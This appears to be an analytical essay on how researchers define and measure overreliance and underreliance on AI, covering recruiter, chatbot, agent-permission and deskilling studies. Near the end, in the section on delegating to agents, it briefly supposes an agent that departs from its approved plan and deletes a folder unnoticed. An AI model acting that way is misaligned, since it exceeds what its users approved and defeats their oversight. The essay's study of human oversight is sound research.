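A participant can open a reading without thinking about it, so a full score on this measure doesn't prove good reasoning. The measure also treats complete verification as the ideal, but someone who opens two of the four readings may be using their time well if the aid is almost never wrong and its errors are easy to fix.

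### The recruiters' extra ten seconds

Time is a cruder measure of checking, but it is much easier to collect. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each for a software engineering position and decide whom to interview, based only on applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew who was good at mathematics. Recruiters clicked to open sections of each application, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

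One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time or almost always, and knew how accurate its AI was. The first 12 applications were practice. The table covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figure for each AI group is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's AI.

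| | Right decisions | Score including confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75 percent AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85 percent AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Near-perfect AI | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did worse with the 85 percent AI than with the 75 percent AI. The difference on the decisions themselves was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The difference was clearer on the score that accounted for recruiters' confidence (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls). Buijsman writes that recruiters with the better AI also made fewer clicks, but that difference could easily be chance too (*p* = 0.29), and only the difference in time is beyond reasonable doubt.

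Even the difference in time is weak evidence that good AI made recruiters less attentive. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75 percent AI spent ten seconds longer. They may have used the extra time to weigh their own judgment against advice they doubted, which recruiters without AI didn't have to do.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a formal model. A recruiter can accept the AI's answer or examine the candidate, which takes effort but guarantees a correct decision. If a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort subtracts *C*, examining is worth 1 − *C*, and accepting is worth the probability that the AI is right. Suppose *C* is 0.1. If the AI's answer is 75 percent likely to be right, the recruiter examines the candidate and always decides correctly. If it is 95 percent likely to be right, the recruiter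 accepts it and is right 95 percent of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, yet the recruiter gains by using it, since accepting its answer is worth 0.95 and examining is worth only 0.9. By the expectation standard, this recruiter does not overrely on the AI, provided the effort of examining is subtracted from the value of the decision.

The real recruiters could not become certain by trying harder, since without AI they were right only 72.3 percent of the time. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) points out that those with the AI that was 85 percent accurate would have done far better by accepting every recommendation. Their interventions lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, so if anything they intervened too much. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one altogether.

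This is a serious problem for any version of the reasoning standard that equates good reasoning with independent thought. Experienced recruiters seem to have gained less from the near-perfect AI, which raised accuracy by 10.9 points among recruiters with a lot of experience in the field and by 16.8 points among those with little. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters' tendency to think for themselves, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

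A better version of the standard would let people reason about the AI instead of the candidate. A recruiter who concluded from good evidence that the AI was the better judge could then accept all its recommendations. But recruiters here had only eight practice rounds with the AI, in which the 85 percent version would be right about 6.8 times on average and the 75 percent version 6 times. That was too little evidence to tell the two apart, so recruiters had to rely on the instructions. The instructions also described the better AI more favorably, which is why Collins doubts that the accuracy figures themselves caused the difference.

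### Checking a chatbot

Clicks and time spent show what people did, but not why. To learn more about people's reasons, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 16 participants think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Participants treated contradictions within an answer as a sign that it was unreliable. They also looked for sources, and were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the sources were helpful.

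The researchers then tested these features on 308 people, who answered difficult questions with the help of prepared responses. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When an explanation contradicted itself, people accepted fewer wrong answers.

By the outcome standard, the links clearly helped. Yet Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that people opened one or more of them only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the credibility of the websites may have mattered more than the content of the pages. If so, many participants improved their reliance without checking anything. A respectable web address can be a legitimate clue, but chatbots sometimes cite real pages that do not support their answers,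 and a person who judges links by their addresses would miss that.

Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting the evidence one click away, in the same window as the AI's verdicts on factual claims. They asked 208 people to judge the verdicts and, for each of eight claims, to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less turned to the evidence. This fits with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people caught more errors when checking took less effort. However, Warren and colleagues relied partly on what participants said they had used.

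Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. A browser extension logged the web pages that 199 people visited while answering six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with the chatbot's answer, which was right three times out of six, and a button that opened a web search. Participants could also use any other source.

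Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, and their prior trust in chatbots mattered more than the properties of the answer. This is hard to reconcile with good reasoning, which would lead people to check doubtful answers more than plausible ones. The links that the chatbot supplied accounted for only 1 percent of the pages participants visited outside AI tools.

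More checking did not reliably produce better answers. Consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. This may be because the researchers chose questions with confusing search results and used the most common misleading result as the chatbot's wrong answer. A diligent participant could therefore find a page that confirmed the mistake. The outcome standard would count accepting the wrong answer as overreliance, even though the participant's effort is hard to fault.

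Yazan and colleagues classify some participants who always checked as underreliant, because these participants wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. That seems harsh when the chatbot was wrong half the time. To remove people who made no real effort, the researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, when the average was about twenty. This is sensible in a paid online study, but by the reasoning standard, the excluded people may be the clearest overreliers.

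These studies mostly use checking to explain overreliance, not to define it. Yazan et al. and Warren et al. both define overreliance mainly as accepting wrong output. Ibrahim et al. came closer to defining it by people's reasoning when they labeled AI incidents by how carefully people had acted.

People may not know why they accepted an answer, which is one reason for caution about defining overreliance by their reasoning. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, half of the possible chatbot answers were written in a warm style, with emojis and an opening line that praised the question. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if its style was warm than if it was neutral. The researchers describe this influence as subconscious. If asked afterwards why they believed the answer, people would probably mention its content rather than its emojis, and they might be sincere.

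Thinking aloud reduces this problem because people report their thoughts as they have them, but it may also change how they behave. When Warren and colleagues tried out their task in observed think-aloud sessions, participants often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers blamed the design of the task and the lack of a time limit, and changed both. The observer's presence may also have contributed, since people tend to be more thorough when watched.

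Researchers can also infer careless reasoning where they have not observed it. Buijsman describes a study of 758 management consultants, in which those who used GPT-4 on a business problem did 23 percent worse than those who worked without it. The drop was larger among consultants who had been briefly trained to use the model. Buijsman thinks they probably copied its output with less independent thought. That may well be right, but a consultant who thought hard and still believed a plausible mistake would have given the same poor answer.

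### Is a reliable machine reason enough?

Some philosophers would defend the officer who approves loans without reading them. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain why it is true. Most people who use a thermometer couldn't say how it works, but they are justified in believing its reading. Durán and Jongsma applied this view to medical AI in 2021. In passages that Buijsman quotes, they hold that doctors can be justified in trusting a program's chemotherapy dose because the program is reliable, even if nobody can explain how it arrived at the dose.

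Their notion of reliability draws on test scores but also, Durán writes, on formal methods, the competence of experts and the culture of research around the program. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it scored well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

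Reliabilism doesn't fully dispel the suspicion that the officer did something wrong, because whether a belief is justified depends on which process has to be reliable. Imagine two doctors who accept the same correct dose from the same excellent program. One knows that the hospital tested the program. The other accepts whatever appears on any screen. If the relevant process is the program's calculation, both doctors' beliefs are justified. If it is the doctor's habit, the second doctor's belief is not justified, since the same habit would lead to accepting wrong doses from a worse program. A reliabilist can therefore share the intuition behind the reasoning standard without requiring either doctor to check the dose.

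Buijsman asks a slightly different question, which is whether it is acceptable, when the stakes are high, to use AI that nobody can explain. He leaves open whether a doctor needs an explanation to be justified in believing the program.

The outcome-based reasons rest on the other side's premise that results are what matter. An accurate program does not guarantee accurate decisions, because its users may reject good advice or accept bad advice. Explanations could help them tell good advice from bad. Explanations also help people correct mistakes later, since a rejected applicant cannot challenge reasoning that nobody can state. Buijsman cites an experiment by Spatola in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on it more than those who also received explanations, and kept relying on it when it became less accurate.

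The evidence for this part of the case is mixed. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people accept more wrong answers. Buijsman acknowledges that most studies of AI explanations find little or no benefit. He replies that the explanations in those studies failed to explain, because participants who saw them were no better at predicting what the AI would do. This reply is fair, but it means much of the expected benefit depends on explanations that developers cannot yet provide. He also concedes that nobody can object to an unexplainable system on grounds of outcomes if it still leads to better results.

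The procedural reasons would hold even if the results were identical. People subject to an important decision need to know why it was made so that they can argue their case, plan their lives and hold someone to account. Because the procedural reasons protect the person affected, they apply unevenly. An officer who follows the program without reading a loan application relies on it in the same way whether the loan is approved or rejected, but only a rejected applicant has a strong complaint.

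Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the decision, but not necessarily the AI itself. He describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests which tests would reduce a doctor's uncertainty. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI. A doctor could still rely too much on the system's choice of tests, but would not be approving a diagnosis that nobody could explain.

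### How much checking is enough?

If good reasoning meant verifying every answer, most aids would be useless. An officer who has to redo a program's whole credit assessment saves no time by using the program. Chatbots produce too much material for users to verify it all. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88 percent of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

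But people check an AI's decisions both to catch individual errors and to notice when the system has become less reliable. The second takes much less work, because they can check a sample instead of every case. In another of Buijsman's examples, a health insurer's AI pays high-scoring claims automatically, and the company regularly checks some of them. An employee examines the remaining claims without any AI advice. Suppose the AI pays 1,000 claims a day and the company checks 20. If the AI's error rate rises from 2 to 10 percent, the checkers will go from finding about two errors in a five-day week to finding about ten. They will still miss 98 percent of the wrong payments, but they will soon know that something has changed.

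Here the organization reasons about its policy, and nobody thinks about most individual claims. The arrangement would count as overreliance if the standard applied only to the reasoning behind each decision, but it could be acceptable if the standard applied to the reasoning behind the policy, provided that a wrong payment does little harm. Sampling would be a poor safeguard for chemotherapy doses, because each missed error could kill someone.

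How large the sample should be, or how many readings an operator should open, depends on the error rate, the effort of checking and the harm from a mistake, which are the same quantities the expectation standard uses. The two standards may then lead to the same amount of checking, but a person can still meet one and fail the other. Suppose an officer checks one loan in fifty because the office has always done so, and that happens to be exactly the right number. The officer meets the expectation standard but not the reasoning standard, because he has no good reason for the number, and he will probably keep using it after the program changes.

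Professional rules sometimes set in advance how much checking a person must do. A court expects lawyers to have read the cases they cite, however reliable the tool that found them. The lawyers who submitted six invented cases broke that rule, and would have broken it even if the cases had been real. With such a rule, people don't have to work out how much to check, and others can usually tell whether someone followed it. But a rule can remain in force after it stops serving its purpose. If a hospital requires a pharmacist to open every patient's record before approving a dose, its software can confirm that the pharmacist opened each record, but not that they read it.

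## Where do the definitions disagree, and where do the categories blur?

Suppose Omar and Ines each judge whether the same 100 insurance claims are valid. For each claim, they write down a first answer, see an AI's answer and then give a final answer. The AI is right on 90 claims. Omar and Ines are each right on 80 at first, including all 10 where the AI is wrong. Each therefore initially disagrees with the AI on 30 claims, 20 where the AI is right and 10 where it is wrong.

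Omar always adopts the AI's answer without looking at the claim again, and scores 90. Ines examines every claim. She switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 disagreements where the AI is right and 6 of the 10 where it is wrong, and scores 89.

### Two people, four standards

The table shows the verdict on each of them, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A cue is anything they could have used to tell where the AI was likely to be wrong.

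| Standard | Omar | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Followed 100 of 100 answers | Followed 91 of 100 answers |
| Outcome | Overrelied 10 times | Overrelied 6 times, underrelied 5 times |
| Expectation, no cue | Relied appropriately | Underrelied |
| Expectation, perfect cue | Overrelied | Overrelied slightly |
| Reasoning | Depends on why he followed the AI | No fault, unless she missed a cue she should have noticed |

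Most of Ines's 11 errors come from accepting wrong advice. A manager who saw only the outcome counts might tell her to follow the AI less.

If there is no cue, that would make Ines do worse. The AI is right in two out of three disagreements, so following it is always the better bet. She followed it in only 21 of 30, so she underrelied by the expectation standard. Her case shows the conflict between the two standards that Guo and colleagues described. If she had picked those 21 at random, she could have expected 14 good switches and 7 bad ones, for a score of 87. She scored only two claims higher, which could easily be luck.

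By the reasoning standard, Ines did nothing wrong. She could have learned to defer to the AI only from feedback on her answers, and in this example nobody gives her any.

By the behavior standard, Omar uses the advice more, but the standard can't show whether following 91 or 100 answers is too many. Comparing these figures with the AI's accuracy doesn't answer that question either. Under the definition Schoeffer and colleagues suggest for whole sets of decisions, anyone who follows more than 90 of these answers overrelies, including Ines.

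Omar accepted all ten wrong answers, but without a cue that they were wrong, he had no better strategy. Raees and Papangelis would still object. They conclude that following a highly accurate system on everything is not appropriate, because people who do so are "merely complying with the system". This objection is persuasive if Omar would have followed any program he was given, but much weaker if he knew that the AI was right more often than he was and could not tell its good answers from its bad ones.

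Suppose the AI is wrong on exactly the ten handwritten claims, and that Omar and Ines could have known this. An ideal reasoner would keep their own answer on those ten, follow the AI on the rest and score 100. Omar now overrelies by the expectation standard, although his answers and score are unchanged. The verdict on Ines reverses. The ideal reasoner follows the AI in 20 disagreements and she followed it in 21, so she overrelies by one claim. That extra claim accounts for one of her eleven lost points. She lost the other ten by choosing the wrong claims on which to follow the AI.

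An imperfect cue can still be useful, but only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the disagreements the cue picks out. Suppose 15 of the 30 disagreements concern handwritten claims. If the AI is wrong on 9 of those 15, someone who overrides it on all 15 and follows it otherwise will score 93. If it is wrong on only 6, the same policy will score 87, so Omar and Ines should ignore the handwriting, even though the AI does worse on handwritten disagreements than on the others.

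### Both errors at once

The same person can both overrely and underrely on AI, even though the terms sound like opposites. Ines did both, and so did teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help. They missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them 1.7 percent of the times they were right at first. Being good at the questions did not make a team good at using the AI. One of the strong teams underrelied and one of the weak teams overrelied.

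Overreliance and underreliance can occur in the same decision. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer while another gave the right one, underreliance rose to 64.5 percent. A team that kept its answer because the first AI agreed relied too much on that AI and too little on the other.

A person's average reliance can hide both misuse and disuse. Someone might accept everything a chatbot writes about law and ignore everything it writes about arithmetic, and so follow about the right share of its advice overall. A general warning about chatbots might improve this person's legal decisions, but would give them another reason to ignore correct arithmetic.

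Wadhwa and colleagues argue that people overrely when they fail to detect a system's mistake, but underrely because of how they regard their own expertise. If so, the same health worker could easily miss a chatbot's error about an unfamiliar drug and dismiss its correct advice about childbirth, in which she has years of training. Their evidence is limited, since the patterns they found for underreliance were not statistically significant. They also consider overreliance the more serious error in health care because being conservative is usually safe. But underreliance is not conservative when a worker ignores correct advice to send a patient to the hospital.

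### Agreement that owes nothing to the advice

Researchers disagree about whether to count cases where the user agreed with the AI from the start, as Omar and Ines did on 70 claims. Passi and colleagues define "correct AI reliance" as agreement with correct output, including when the user already had the right answer. By that definition, Ines relied correctly on 85 of 90 claims, or 94 percent. Passi and colleagues attribute the measure to Schemmer and colleagues, whose own ratio leaves out initial agreement and would give Ines 15 out of 20, or 75 percent.

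As von Felten and colleagues note, a person whose answer matches the AI's may have relied on it, but the match alone doesn't show that. Omar relied on the AI for all 100 claims, because he would have accepted the opposite answer on any of them if the AI had given it. Ines would have responded to an opposite answer by looking again, and perhaps kept her own. Their final answers on the 70 claims are identical, but his depended on the AI and hers mostly did not. An experimenter could reveal the difference by reversing the AI's answer on a few of these claims and seeing who followed it.

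### Deliberate reliance under time pressure

Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as typically unintentional, but they also note that people rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a newspaper translator might have ten minutes to publish an evacuation notice during a wildfire. She runs the notice through a translation program, checks the street names and times against the original, and publishes it without reading the rest, which includes a mistranslated sentence about pets.

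By the outcome standard, she overrelied on that sentence. By the expectation standard, she made the better choice if a delay would probably have done more harm than a mistake. There is also little to criticize by the reasoning standard, because she knew the program made errors and checked what mattered most.

These verdicts treat the ten-minute limit as fixed, which is reasonable during a fire. If her editor set the same limit for every article to save money, publishing each one unread might still be her best option, but readers would have good reason to object to the limit. If she had a whole afternoon to translate restaurant reviews and still published them unread, time pressure would not explain her reliance.

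### Accepting part of a long answer

When an AI's answer is long, the amount of overreliance researchers find depends on how finely they divide the text. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant's help. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers in advance. Each answer had three paragraphs, one for each part of the decision, and two of the three answers broke a stated requirement. For example, one proposed a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within one week.

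Participants could accept an answer unchanged or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 66% |
| Accepted a sound answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |

In the group without questions, people asked for changes but left the faulty paragraph in about 18 percent of the time (the gap between 39 and 57 percent). A researcher who scored whole answers would say they rejected a wrong answer. One who scored paragraphs would say they overrelied on the faulty paragraph and perhaps underrelied on a sound one. But a person who asks for a different hotel may just prefer another part of town, so Zheng and colleagues did not classify acceptance as overreliance or requests for changes as underreliance.

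At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In 24 percent of the cases where participants said they had noticed the fault, they had still kept the faulty paragraph. Some may have misremembered because they had just heard the explanation. Others may have decided that the requirement didn't matter, especially since they would never have to install the lock. If someone knowingly accepts a late delivery because she likes the lock, it would be odd to say that she relied too much on the AI.

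The assistant's questions made people more willing to accept both sound and faulty answers. People who were asked questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the answers, compared with 81 seconds without the questions, but they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant. Among people who answered questions, 72 percent kept a faulty paragraph about a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 59 percent when the paragraph was about the part it had not asked about. They may have felt that the assistant's question had settled the matter, or they may have liked a paragraph that followed their stated preference.

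Kim and colleagues observed that people often treated a chatbot's response as a starting point for finding the right answer, so even a wrong response can be useful. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether people achieve their goals, so that relying on a chatbot and failing would count as overreliance. This avoids dividing up the text, but it brings back the problem of luck. By this standard, a traveler who follows a good itinerary and misses a flight because of a rail strike would have overrelied on the chatbot that planned the trip.

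### Delegating to an agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, so its user may never have a single answer to accept. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of its plans. The high approval rate alone does not show overreliance, since most of the commands are probably safe.

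An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5 percent refused when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most programmers.

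By the outcome standard, the other 910 testers overrelied on the agent. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943. On these numbers, a programmer who leaves the requests to the check relies more on automation but is less likely to let such a command through. The check still missed 11 percent, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

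Measures of reliance can disagree once people stop approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, at about 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for new users. They therefore seem more reliant when measured by approvals but less so when measured by interruptions. Anthropic attributes the pattern to new users approving each step, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach is closer to supervising an autopilot than to taking advice, so researchers would need to know what users monitor as well as what they approve.

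The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people examine them more carefully than individual commands, but the extra care helps only if the agent does what it planned. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer might study a plan for twenty minutes and find nothing wrong, then miss the step where the agent departs from it and deletes a folder.

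### Right today, harder to check tomorrow

People who follow correct advice may lose the ability to notice when advice is wrong, or never develop it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two tasks using a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. They did not finish significantly faster than the others, and they scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

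Accepting the assistant's correct code was appropriate by the outcome standard. Whether it was also appropriate by the expectation standard depends on how far ahead one looks. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could, so they had good reason to let the AI write everything. But an employer who needed them to maintain the code for five years would want them to learn the library.

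The reasoning standard better distinguishes people who learned from people who did not. Four participants who had the AI write all their code averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two others who also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, averaged 86 percent. Shen and Tamkin note that the two approaches look nearly the same. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the two who asked questions may have been keener to learn. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also found that skill was more closely related to how much independent reasoning people kept doing than to how often they asked for help.

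Larger experiments suggest that people do perform worse without AI right after using it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments on 1,222 people doing mathematics and reading tasks. AI help improved their performance at first, but their performance dropped sharply once they lost access. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people who had AI help in judging news became worse at detecting fake items on their own, though not at recognizing real ones. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), worse performance right after using AI doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill.

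The evidence on experienced professionals is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those they performed without AI in the three months after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections, including that the patients in the two periods differed and that detection of advanced growths did not decline significantly.

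In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no significant loss of skill. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures before the AI and 27.2 percent after it. However, the AI had not improved their detection rate, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The seven less experienced doctors did find more polyps with the AI, and did not end up worse than they began. That is better evidence against a loss of skill, although three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

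Ibrahim and colleagues, who would class a habit of this kind as overdependence, point out that losing a skill is less worrying when the tool is very reliable and the skill is narrow, as with calculators and mental arithmetic. The loss matters more when the person's job is to catch the tool's mistakes. A hospital might therefore have its doctors work without AI one day a month to keep in practice. If the AI is good, they will miss some polyps on those days that it would have found. By the expectation standard, they will be underrelying on it unless the benefit to later patients also counts.
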